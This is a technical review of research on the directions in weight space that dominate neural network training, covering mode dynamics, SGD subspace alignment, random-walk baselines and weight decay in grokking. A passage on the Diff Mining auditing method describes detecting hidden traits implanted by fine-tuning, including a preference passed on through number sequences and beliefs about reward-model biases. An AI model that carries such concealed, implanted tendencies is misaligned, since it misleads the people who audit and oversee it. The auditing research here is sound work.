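Honarvar first trained networks with one hidden layer to compute the sine function, in 15 runs with 32, 64 or 128 hidden units. After 20,000 passes through the data, the top ten modes in the output ranking reconstructed what the networks had learned with an average R² of 0.998. The 64-unit network had 193 modes in total. Later in training, when the loss had begun to rise on some steps, reconstructions from ten modes were less accurate and more variable.

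Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions did poorly, but they are a weak baseline because a random 10-dimensional subspace of a 193-dimensional space contains, on average, only about 5 percent of an update's squared length.

The next experiments used transformers with 13,000 to 39,000 parameters and three tasks. In copying, the network repeats the most recent content symbol in its input. In induction, it finds an earlier occurrence of a symbol and outputs the symbol that followed. In random-label memorisation, it learns an arbitrary answer for each sequence.

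Honarvar counts the modes involved using the participation ratio, which is 1 divided by the sum of the modes' squared shares of the total output effect. Five modes with equal shares give a ratio of 5, and two modes with shares of 90 and 10 percent give about 1.2. Across 225 runs per task, the average ratio was 3.8 for copying, 11.0 for induction and 13.0 for random labels. The ratio rose with sequence length and vocabulary size for induction and random labels, but hardly changed for copying. This makes sense if the ratio reflects how much a network has to learn, since random labels are separate facts with no common rule.

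These ratios describe a single stage of training, after 50,000 passes. In one induction setting, the ratio calculated from the modes' total contributions over several stages was only about 2, so there is no single answer to how many directions a task needs. The SVD of the change in the output matrix (ΔW) gave a similar number of dimensions for all three tasks, so a researcher who looked only at ΔW would have missed the difference in their ratios.

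In the smallest setting, one mode was enough to match the trained network's chosen answer on every induction sequence. Copying took two modes, and random labels took nearly ten. All these results come from the networks' training sequences.

### Blocking the leading modes during training

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the network needed those modes to learn. To test whether it did, Honarvar trained a transformer on induction, with 864 sequences for training and 216 held out, and found its leading modes in the output ranking. Honarvar then retrained the network from the same initial parameters, but removed the part of the gradient along the top one, three or five modes at every step, so the network could never move in those directions. This is a stricter test than Xu's removal of trajectory components from finished networks, because the network has a chance to learn the task another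 way.

Two controls used the same procedure with other directions. The motion-matched control blocked modes with similar amounts of motion but smaller effects on the outputs. The scrambled control shuffled the entries of the leading modes within each parameter block, such as a weight matrix, and flipped some of their signs. This kept each block's share of the motion but changed which parameters moved together.

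| Blocked directions | One blocked, step 7,000 | Three blocked, step 7,000 | Five blocked, step 7,000 | Range at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Leading modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% | 35–48% |
| Motion-matched modes | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 93–98% |
| Scrambled modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 99.5% |

The figures are held-out accuracies, averaged over five seeds. Each sequence contains three symbols that could be the answer (the right one and two fillers), so picking one of them at random would give 33 percent. Judged against that baseline, the networks without their leading modes had learned almost nothing about induction by step 7,000.

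The scrambled control is weak evidence because, in a network with 13,472 parameters, a scrambled direction has almost no overlap with any gradient, so blocking it was bound to change little. The motion-matched control is more informative because it shows that blocking a direction along which the weights moved a lot isn't enough to stop learning. However, if the weights moved much further along a leading mode than along all the others, they would have moved much less along even its closest match.

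Blocking five modes did less harm than blocking three, so the damage didn't grow steadily with the number blocked. Training stopped at step 10,000, and the blocked networks might have recovered with more training. The modes came from a finished run with the same initial parameters and training data, so the experiment explains that run in hindsight but doesn't show that anyone could have identified the modes in advance.

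### Images and a language model

For larger networks, Honarvar averaged each mode's effect over several points on the straight line between checkpoints. Five of these networks, each with about 730,000 parameters, were trained on CIFAR-100 photographs as autoencoders, which compress an image and then redraw it. The 50 modes with the most motion accounted for 44 percent of the total motion and reconstructed the change in the redrawn pixels with an R² of 0.912 on held-out images. The other 56 percent of the motion therefore contributed little to the final pictures.

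The order of the modes was less helpful. In the one run that Honarvar examined at every cutoff, the top ten modes gave a negative R², which is worse than predicting the same value for every pixel. Scrambling the 50 modes within each parameter block also made R² negative (−0.909 on average), so it matters which weights move together.

The language model was Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model with publicly released checkpoints from throughout its training. Honarvar used 51 checkpoints, which give 50 updates and 50 modes. The outputs were the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each of 50,304 possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The output ranking used 128 passages of text, and the scores below come from 128 others. The table also gives the KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and the reconstructed ones.

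| Modes kept | R², output ranking | R², motion ranking | KL, output ranking | KL, motion ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.121 | 76.6 | 27.3 |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.134 | 58.3 | 22.1 |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0.741 | 50.9 | 41.7 |
| 20 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 27.4 | 43.7 |
| 50 (all) | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With five modes, the output ranking reconstructs the logit changes far better than the motion ranking (0.728 against 0.134). Even the top mode in the output ranking does better alone than the five modes that moved furthest. The two rankings are similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but they differ in their top modes, which are the ones researchers usually interpret. Adding the sixth to tenth modes of the motion ranking closes the gap, so at least one of them probably has a very large effect on the output.

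The word "dominant" therefore needs a qualifier, because a direction can account for most of the motion of the weights without accounting for most of the change in the outputs. Back-and-forth movement counts in full towards motion, but its effects on the outputs largely cancel. The outputs may also be insensitive to some directions. An analysis that keeps the few largest singular values, as the spectral edge does, identifies the directions of greatest motion, which may not be the most important ones for behaviour.

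Which directions dominate the change in the outputs depends on how that change is measured. With five modes, the motion ranking has a lower KL divergence than the output ranking, and its reconstruction matches the trained model's most likely next token in 8.6 percent of passages, compared with none for the output ranking. Honarvar made this comparison on one model, after the main analysis.

### Why a high R² can go with useless predictions

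The 20-mode reconstruction has an R² of 0.967, but its top next token never matches the trained model's. Honarvar explains that R² measures fit across all 50,304 logits, while the predicted token depends only on the largest one.

Every reconstruction in the table with 20 modes or fewer has a higher KL divergence than a model that gave every token the same probability. Such a model's KL divergence would be at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,304 (this calculation is not in the paper). The omitted modes evidently cancel large errors in the ones that are kept. This may also explain why the motion ranking has the lower KL divergence when few modes are kept, since modes with less effect on the outputs do less damage when the modes that offset them are missing.

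A high R² may also come from changes that are the same in every passage. Early in training, a language model learns which tokens are common, which shifts their logits regardless of the text. The score removes each passage's average logit but not this shared pattern, so a few modes that captured it could score well without distinguishing between passages. Subtracting each token's average change across passages before calculating R² would test this.

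Saving checkpoints more often helped somewhat. With 101 checkpoints, a reconstruction from 80 of the 100 modes agreed with the trained model's prediction in 64 percent of passages, but that many modes is hardly a compact description. The number of modes needed for 90 percent of the output effect rose from 13 to 21 when the number of available modes doubled, so these counts partly reflect how often the developers saved the model.

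### What the modes leave open

Top-K reconstruction tests the subspace spanned by the K modes, not the individual modes, because it projects every update onto that subspace and any other K perpendicular directions spanning it would give the same result. Only the experiment that blocked a single mode is direct evidence about one direction. In one induction setting, the subspace spanned by the five leading modes also changed with the checkpoint schedule. Its overlap with the subspace found from checkpoints ten times as frequent was only 0.53, where 1 would mean identical subspaces.

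Honarvar also measures how large a mode's effect is, but not whether the effect forms an orderly pattern across inputs, as Xu's definition of a functional mode requires. Nobody has yet labeled the modes by what they do, such as "lowers the scores of rare words". The method doesn't locate them in heads, layers or circuits, and Honarvar hasn't tested whether they recur in other runs.

Anything that training runs have in common may be easier to find in their outputs than in their weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) reports that networks with different architectures, sizes and optimisers followed paths through the same low-dimensional region when the researchers described each network by its predictions. This could happen even if no two networks shared directions in their weights.

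A mode's effect can also change during training, even though the mode is a fixed pattern of weights. When Honarvar calculated every effect at Pythia's initial parameters, all 50 modes together gave an R² of −0.018. A label that fits a mode at the end of training may therefore not describe its earlier effect.

Fine-tuning changes a model less, so the effects of weight changes on its outputs may be steadier. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) updated one layer of a 4-billion-parameter model along a gradient and compared the change in a logit with the change predicted from the starting weights. The prediction held for steps of length up to 0.01 and failed at 0.1. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model with LoRA and compared it with a version in which the effects of weight changes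 stayed fixed at their starting values. Penalizing distance from the starting weights brought the two closer with almost no loss of accuracy, but a gap remained. On film reviews, the KL divergence between them fell only from 0.54 to 0.43.

The useful directions can also change quickly. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) trained small models on several tasks, overtrained them on one until they got worse at another, and then briefly retrained them on the full mixture. The main directions of the task's gradients just before this retraining contained only a modest part of the weight change that restored the lost ability, and the useful directions drifted substantially within 100 steps. For LoRA adapters, the space spanned by the first few retraining steps contained 77 percent of the change, though some overlap was inevitable because those steps are part of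 the change. Because of the drift, a researcher monitoring training with modes would have to keep recalculating them, which Honarvar leaves to future work.

### Comparing outputs without decomposing the weights

An auditor who only wants to know what fine-tuning taught a model may not need directions at all. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text. For a token v and a context x, the difference is

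Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_FT(x) − ℓᵛ_B(x)

where ℓ_FT and ℓ_B are the fine-tuned and base models' logits. With the recommended settings, they use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears in the lists. The most frequent tokens serve as a description of the fine-tuning.

This works because narrow training affects a model's predictions even on unrelated text. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" was higher than in the base model in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts. Another model had learned to prefer cats by training only on number sequences, and its list included "kitten" and "furry".

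Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which looks for relevant tokens in the average difference between the two models' activations. On the baking models, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, including when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as baking text. The method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* amplifies the logit difference while the model writes, so that rare behaviours appear more often. Diff Mining only reads the logit differences, so the auditor doesn't have to find an amplification strength that keeps the text coherent.

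The team also tested the model trained to hold 52 beliefs about the biases of reward models. Its list contained tokens related to at least a third of them, including "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "decimal". These tokens give limited information, since "Kotlin" points to a programming language but not to the belief that reward models dislike nullable types in Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens to beliefs because they had the full list of 52. The tokens also depended on the text. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought up "odds".

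Diff Mining can also separate several changes without analyzing the weights. The team arranged the logit differences in a matrix, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximated it as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. For a model trained on both baking and programming facts, this produced five groups of tokens. One concerned baking, another mostly concerned code, and the other three were mainly fragments of words in capitals, word endings and miscellaneous words.

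### What the directions add

Diff Mining needs only the two models' logits and returns words an auditor can read. Mode Dynamics needs checkpoints from throughout training, which publishers of fine-tuned models rarely release, and returns vectors with one number per model parameter. It also needs text to calculate the vectors' effects, so both methods can miss a trigger that the text doesn't contain. Like Diff Mining, Goel and colleagues' adapters describe a weight difference as a whole. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) imitates fine-tuning without changing any weights, by estimating the shift in logits that a training example would cause and adding it to the model's outputs.

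Unlike a list of tokens, the directions let researchers intervene. The list shows that a model now favours "cake", but it doesn't identify the weight changes responsible. With the directions, a researcher can block a mode and see what the network then fails to learn. Modes also show at what stage of training an output change happened. Both advantages matter more to developers, who have the checkpoints, than to outside auditors.

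It is still unclear whether single modes have meanings. Combining the two methods could test this, since a mode's contribution to a language model's outputs is already a list of logit changes. For the model trained on baking and programming, a researcher could run the Diff Mining count on each mode separately. If one mode raised baking words and another raised programming words, that would be evidence for the feature or functional-mode reading. If every mode raised a mixture and only their sum was interpretable, an auditor would learn as much from comparing the two models' outputs.

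## Checking whether the directions come from learning or from the optimiser

Weights can move a long way in one direction without the network learning anything from that movement. Weight decay, the optimiser's update rule and noise from randomly chosen training examples can all concentrate movement in a few directions. Researchers have tested for these effects by confining training to chosen directions, changing the optimiser, and separating out the part of each update that comes from weight decay.

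### Training inside the sharpest directions

The oldest of these tests goes back to Gur-Ari and colleagues, who found that the gradient soon lies mostly in the subspace of the Hessian's top eigenvectors. In a classification task with k classes, this subspace has k dimensions. It changed little after about the first 100 steps, although individual eigenvectors inside it sometimes rotated quickly. Because a small step reduces the loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, they reasoned that steps confined to the subspace would work almost as well as full steps, and that learning might happen mostly there.

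One of their measurements shows that the alignment alone is weak evidence of learned content. They measured alignment by the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient, which is high when the gradient lies in the top subspace. The cosine was 0.96 or 0.97 in networks that classified handwritten digits, and still 0.86 when they assigned the labels at random, so that no rule connected images to labels.

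Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the idea directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained each network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here estimated the gradient from random batches of 50 examples, until, on a running average, the gradient's component in the top-k subspace was more than 95 percent as long as the whole gradient. They then continued training with ordinary SGD, with only the part of each update inside the subspace, or with only the part outside it. They recalculated the eigenvectors at every step.

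| Network | Training data | Size of the subspace (k) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer MLP, 200 units wide | 5,000 handwritten digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Three-layer convolutional network, width 32 | 5,000 small photographs | 10 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer transformer, 64 dimensions, eight heads | 1,000 film-review sentences | 2 | 0.001 |

In all three networks, the loss stopped falling and slowly rose in the long run when training was confined to the subspace, but fell as fast as with ordinary SGD when training was confined to the directions outside it, even though this discarded most of every update. The networks still had much to learn at the switch, since the convolutional network was classifying about 53 percent of its training examples correctly and the transformer about 69 percent. Training inside the subspace also failed in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8,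 and with the optimiser Adam.

Song and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss to a steep-sided valley whose floor slopes gently downwards. Batch noise keeps pushing the network slightly up the sides, where the gradient points almost entirely across the valley. Progress comes from the small part of the gradient that points along the floor. Their example is the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9 percent of its length points along x, but y accounts for 71 percent of the remaining loss.

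If the alignment comes from noise in SGD, removing the noise should remove it. Switching from SGD to gradient descent on all the data quickly reduced the share of the gradient in the subspace to nearly zero, and switching back restored it. The two methods still followed almost the same path through parameter space. Smaller batches and artificially added noise increased the alignment.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, prove a version of this for quadratic losses with many dimensions. If the steep directions are much steeper than the rest, there is a range of learning rates at which steps along the steep directions raise the expected loss and steps along the others lower it. Song and colleagues' example illustrates this with two training examples, whose gradients along x at the point above are 60 and −40. With their learning rate of 0.0001, a step moves x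 from 0.01 to either 0.004 or 0.014. The average of x² rises from 0.000100 to 0.000106, so the average loss rises even though the average step points downhill. By the same calculation, any learning rate between about 0.00008 and 0.4 raises the average loss along x at that point and lowers it along y.

Large learning rates align gradients with the dominant subspace even without batch noise. The weights then oscillate along the steep directions while the loss falls through movement along flatter ones. Song and colleagues again found that training failed when they restricted updates to the dominant subspace.

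The top Hessian directions seem to matter for the first part of learning. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) restricted training to the subspace of these directions starting at step 30, and the loss kept falling until about step 50. Networks trained from the start with the subspace removed often matched ordinary SGD, but at larger learning rates their curvature kept growing and training often diverged. When they weighted the two parts of the update differently, favouring the part outside the subspace gave the lowest training loss, while favouring the part inside it gave the best test accuracy. Steps along sharp directions therefore seem to keep training stable, a role in the training process that needn't correspond to any circuit or feature.

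### When the alignment is meaningful

In some problems the top subspace does contain what the network learns. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) studies data from k classes, with the points in each class scattered around that class's average. It proves that when the scatter is small enough, the weights of a single-layer network soon lie almost entirely in the span of the k class averages. The top eigenvectors of the Hessian lie in the same span. If the averages are perpendicular, the weights for each class point towards that class's average and away from the others. These directions count as features, since each one represents a class.

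They also studied a two-layer network on a problem that a single layer cannot solve, in which each class consists of two clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The alignment holds separately in each layer. The second layer has four outstanding Hessian directions if training finds a good classifier. Training finds a bad one with a probability that doesn't vanish, and then the weights align with fewer directions. Alignment therefore isn't evidence that the network succeeded, though the number of directions may indicate how many clouds it has learned to tell apart.

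Ben Arous and colleagues' theorems describe where the weights end up in a problem whose only useful information is the class averages, while Song and colleagues' experiments test what further steps accomplish in networks that have more to learn. Both results could plausibly hold if networks learn a coarse separation of the classes in the top subspace early in training and learn the rest outside it. The short run of progress that Zakarin and Singh saw would suggest that this early learning happens.

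These results don't settle what the dominant directions of an update are, because a large gradient need not lead to a large movement. With SGD, the steps across the valley mostly cancel, while those along the floor add up. Song and colleagues note that in the two-variable example the main direction of the path is close to y, although the top Hessian eigenvector is x. Adam further reduces the share of movement in the top subspace. Averaged over the first 1,000 steps, Adam with momentum moved the transformer's weights 2.66 units per unit of gradient outside the top subspace and 0.0004 inside it, while plain gradient descent gave 0.01 for both. The main directions of a trajectory are therefore mostly ones that count as flat in these Hessian experiments, and studying them requires a different null baseline.

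### What a random walk would give

A random walk provides a baseline. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in a high-dimensional space looks low-dimensional, even though its steps are independent.

The reason is that early steps are part of every later position. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, independent steps of length 1 are almost perpendicular to each other. The dot product of the positions after s and t steps is then the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. Principal component analysis depends only on the table of these dot products, so the table determines how much variance each component takes. There are three common ways to set up the analysis:

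- If the researcher subtracts the average position first, the components follow cosine waves over time, and their variances are proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k takes 6/(π²k²) of the total. The first takes 61 percent and the second 15 percent.
- If the researcher measures displacement from the starting point, the waves have to start at zero, and the variances are proportional to 1/(2k − 1)². These sum to π²/8, so component k takes 8/(π²(2k − 1)²), which is 81 percent for the first and 9 percent for the second.
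- If the researcher also scales every displacement to the same length, each entry of the table becomes min(s, t)/√(st). The waves are then Bessel functions, and component k takes 4/j², where j is the k-th zero of the Bessel function J₀. The first two zeros are 2.405 and 5.520, which give 69 and 13 percent.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the first result, and the other two are new calculations by the same method. They also showed that momentum doesn't change the shares in a long walk, and that a steady drift adds a first component along the drift. They applied the analysis to ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and found variances resembling those of a random walk with a large drift. The first component exceeded the random-walk value, especially late in training.

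### The backbone of a 51-million-parameter model

The baseline matters for a claim in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026). Xu trained a language model with 51 million parameters on simple children's stories for 10,000 steps and saved its weights every 200 steps. One direction accounted for most of the displacement from the start. Xu calls this direction the backbone and attributes it to the optimiser.

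Xu doesn't compare the backbone with a random walk. The comparison below is new and uses the formulas above.

| Measurement | Random walk with equal steps | Xu's model |
|---|---|---|
| First component's share, displacement from the start | 81% | 78–81% |
| First component's share, displacements scaled to equal length | 69% | 71–72% |
| Second component's share, displacements scaled to equal length | 13% | 12% |
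| Cosine between a 200-step update and the first direction | About 0.14 (0.20 falling to 0) | 0.15–0.34 early, about 0.11 late |

The shares closely match what a random walk would produce, so they are not evidence of a special direction. The closeness is partly luck, because the model's steps were not equal: the learning rate rose for 1,500 steps and then fell. In a random walk whose steps shrank steadily to zero, the first component's share would be about 89 percent, and a slow start would lower it.

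The last row of the table shows the alignment of the updates, which Xu presents as the main evidence that the optimiser creates the backbone. Xu reports that it is 20 to 30 times higher than a noise floor of about 0.01. That floor would suit a direction calculated from a different run, but this direction is calculated from the same 50 updates. In a random walk the updates would be perpendicular and the first component would be a weighted sum of them, so the squares of their 50 cosines with it would add up to 1. A typical cosine is then 1/√50, or about 0.14. Early updates have more weight because they are part of more positions, so the cosine falls from 0.20 at the start to zero at the end.

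The alignment peaked at about 0.34 in one run and 0.32 in the other, only 1.6 to 1.7 times the 0.20 for the earliest updates in a random walk. The 0.32 peak came near step 1,700, soon after the learning rate reached its maximum. In a random walk, larger updates also align more closely.

Other measurements distinguish Xu's model from a random walk. The main directions of the first 4,000 steps and the last 6,000 had a cosine of 0.32, whereas two independent stretches of a walk would give nearly zero. Among ten successive updates, the largest singular value was on average 2.17 times the second largest, whereas equal independent updates would give a ratio close to 1. The loss also became up to 12 times as sensitive to movement along the backbone as to movement along random directions. Successive updates evidently share a direction, and weight decay is one possible source because Xu used an unusually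 strong setting. At the highest learning rate, it shrinks every weight by about a tenth between two checkpoints (0.001 × 0.5 × 200).

The backbone also appears to be only weakly related to the model's abilities. A tenth of the training texts required the model to recall a value paired with a codeword earlier in the text. When the gap between codeword and recall was unlike those in training, the model's accuracy swung up and down, between 40 and 78 percent in one run. Xu calculated the direction from a peak to the next trough, and only 4 to 10 percent of its squared length lay along the backbone. The direction also changed from one swing to the next, so the ability did not correspond to any single direction.

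### Changing the optimiser

Xu tested the optimiser's role directly by replacing AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, with SGD. According to the abstract, this eliminates the backbone structure. But between steps 600 and 2,000, the first component accounted for 61.5 percent of the displacement with AdamW and 100 percent with SGD, so SGD has the stronger backbone by the measure that defines it. Xu's point is that SGD moved the weights in a straight line, without the varied movement around it that AdamW produced.

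Weight decay alone can explain the straight line, since it moves a network that learns little straight towards the origin. The SGD networks learned little, with final losses of 8.12 without momentum and 5.10 with it, compared with 1.59 for AdamW.

A new calculation supports this explanation. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, as is usual for models of this type, the vector of the 25 million weights analysed has a length of about 100. With Xu's learning rates and weight decay, decay alone would move the weights about 40 units between steps 600 and 2,000 without momentum, and about 55 with it. Xu measured 40.2 and 54.2 respectively. The transformer therefore barely trained, so the experiment can't show whether a backbone would appear if the network learned well with another optimiser.

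In the other test, Xu varied β₂, which sets how many recent gradients AdamW uses to normalise each weight's step. A β₂ of 0.99 covers roughly 100 steps, and 0.80 covers about five.

| β₂ | First component, scaled | First component, unscaled | Total displacement | Best accuracy on codeword recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68.8% | 83.1% | 120 | 95.1% |
| 0.95 | 68.3% | 82.5% | 123 | 93.9% |
| 0.90 | 66.7% | 80.8% | 128 | 81.4% |
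| 0.80 | 63.8% | 79.0% | 141 | 68.2% |
| 0 | 52.5% | 81.3% | 160,000 | 0.5% |

The share fell by about five points with scaling and four without as β₂ went from 0.99 to 0.80. Xu describes the last row, where β₂ is zero, as training without this normalisation. In the standard formula, however, setting β₂ to zero divides each step by the size of the current gradient alone, so a weight whose gradient is near zero takes an enormous step. This probably explains why the weights moved more than a thousand times as far and the model learned nothing useful. The unscaled share was still 81 percent, so a dominant component can appear even in a failed run.

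The sweep shows that the optimiser influences the geometry of the path, but it doesn't separate that influence from learning, because accuracy on codeword recall also changed with β₂. A cleaner test would compare runs that use different optimisers but reach the same abilities.

### Weight decay takes over the spectral edge

In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu separates the two influences more precisely. An AdamW update is exactly the sum of a gradient part and a weight decay part, which is the current weights multiplied by a small negative number. Xu projected both parts onto the leading direction of the last five updates to the attention weights and calculated how much each contributed to the movement along it.

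The experiments covered two tasks. In one, a network with about 150,000 parameters trained on 50 sequences to track how deeply brackets were nested. In the other, SCAN, a network with 1.5 million parameters trained on 2,048 pairs to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. The networks grokked in all three runs of each task with weight decay, and in none of the runs without it.

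| Share of movement along the leading direction that came from gradients | Before grokking | At grokking | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

According to Xu, the leading direction first serves learning and then, once the network generalises, serves compression, as weight decay shrinks the weights without changing what the network does. This describes SCAN well, but in the bracket task gradients again supplied most of the movement late in training, so weight decay dominated the direction only temporarily.

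The short window is another reason for caution. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) used the singular values of recent updates to detect grokking in a two-layer network. With windows of five or ten updates, the detector also fired in all three control runs that did not grok. It fired in none of them with windows of 20 or 30. Xu's decomposition measures something different, but it also uses a window of five.

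### The ablation paradox

Xu found that moving the bracket network's weights along the leading direction after grokking hardly changed the output, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.00005. But removing the two leading directions from the attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.58 on average over three seeds, and by 0.49 in SCAN. Removing two random directions lowered it by less than 0.0001. Xu concludes that the network's function depends on where the direction points but not on movement along it.

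This explanation has a problem, because removing a direction means moving the weights along it until their component in that direction is zero. The two experiments therefore differ in how far they move the weights, and a short movement can be harmless when a long one is not. Xu's measurement of the curvature along the direction, 0.078, makes this plausible. The loss rises by about half the curvature times the squared distance, so a movement of 0.1 raises it by 0.0004 and a movement of 10 raises it by about 3.9. Extrapolating that far is crude, but the network's weights had a total length of 15.3, so movements of this size are possible.

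How far the weights move when a direction is removed depends on how much of them lies along it. Weight decay is a reason to expect a lot, because if it supplies nearly all the movement along the leading direction, that direction may lie close to the weight vector itself. Removing it would then delete much of the attention weights, and any network would fail. Small movements along it would scale all the attention weights slightly up or down, which a network can usually tolerate.

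Xu's paper doesn't rule out that the damage depends on how much weight is removed. Xu argues against an effect of size because the random controls removed the same number of directions, but those controls removed far less weight. The bracket network has roughly 131,000 attention weights, so two random directions account for about 0.0015 percent of the weights' squared length on average. Xu doesn't report the cosine between the leading direction and the weights, or a control that removes the same amount of weight in another way.

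One comparison in the paper fits the simpler explanation. In a SCAN network that was trained without weight decay and had only memorised its examples, removing the leading directions lowered accuracy by 0.03, compared with 0.49 in the network trained with weight decay. Without weight decay, nothing pulls the leading direction towards the weight vector. Xu attributes the smaller drop to the edge having almost vanished in that network, and both explanations could be true.

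The simpler explanation may not cover every case. In the bracket task, removing the directions lowered accuracy by 0.26 to 0.62 at different phases of training, and gradients supplied most of the movement in some of these phases. A gradient-driven direction can also overlap with the weights, since gradients built the weights, but the paper does not measure the overlap. A useful control would be to shrink all the attention weights until they had lost as much squared length as the ablation removes. If that lowered accuracy as much, the ablation would show only that the network needs its attention weights. Honarvar's matched controls for blocking modes during training address a similar problem.

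### Whether movement from weight decay is empty

Even if the late direction is mostly weight decay, it can still affect the network. Xu continued training the bracket network after grokking with different amounts of weight decay. Accuracy was 97.3 percent without weight decay and 98.2 percent at the original setting, so the network no longer needed weight decay to keep its algorithm. Xu also trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the nesting depth from the network's activations. The probe's R² rose from 0.85 to 0.99 without weight decay and fell to 0.71 when Xu doubled the weight decay. A small nonlinear probe scored 0.99 throughout, so weight decay had made the depth harder to read with a linear method without removing the information. This complicates the feature reading, because weight changes that hardly affect the outputs can change which properties appear as directions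 in the activations.

Weight decay also influences whether the network generalises, as Xu's runs without it show. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) argues that weight decay induces feature learning, and predicts that the time before a network generalises is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. The paper tested this on a grid of 7,560 settings for networks that add numbers modulo 23, and the observed times followed the prediction across the region where networks grokked.

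### Three classes of edge and a prediction for language models

Xu sorts spectral edges into three classes according to whether gradients or weight decay drive them after grokking.

| Class | Task | Movement from gradients late in training | Rotation between windows | How well the direction's effect tracks the task (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Modular arithmetic | "High" | "Moderate" | "High" |
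| Mixed | Brackets | 87% | 18° | 0.80 |
| Compression | SCAN | 2% | 8° | 0.04 |

The functional class contains the Fourier modes that Xu found for modular arithmetic. The paper describes this class only qualitatively. In the compression class, the direction hardly turns and is almost unrelated to the task.

Xu proposes that the class depends on spare capacity. When a network has many more parameters than its task needs, its weights can shrink in many directions without harming performance, so weight decay dominates the edge. Xu therefore predicts that in large language models the edge will mostly belong to the compression class and will reflect shrinking weights instead of feature learning. If so, an auditor who interpreted the leading directions of such a model's training updates would mostly be labelling the effects of weight decay.

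The evidence for this prediction is thin, with only one task in each class. The results on the three tasks also don't match the networks' capacity neatly. The bracket network had about 3,000 parameters per training sequence and the SCAN network about 730 per training pair, so by this simple measure the bracket network had more spare capacity and should have been more compressed. Counting every position in a sequence as an example would change the comparison, but Xu doesn't say which measure applies. Language models usually train on many more word fragments than they have parameters, which could mean they have little spare capacity.

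Xu has measured the spectral edge in models with 51 million and 124 million parameters, but has split it into gradient and weight-decay parts only in networks with up to 1.5 million. The split would be straightforward in a larger model, because the weight-decay part of an AdamW update depends only on the current weights, the learning rate and the weight-decay setting.

The prediction is also less relevant to fine-tuning than to training from scratch. Xu used a weight decay of 1 in the lifecycle experiments, while fine-tuning often combines a weight decay of about 0.01 with a learning rate of about 0.00001. With those settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by only about 0.01 percent over 1,000 steps. It is therefore unlikely to determine the leading directions of a fine-tuned model's ΔW, although batch noise and the components that all activations share still could.
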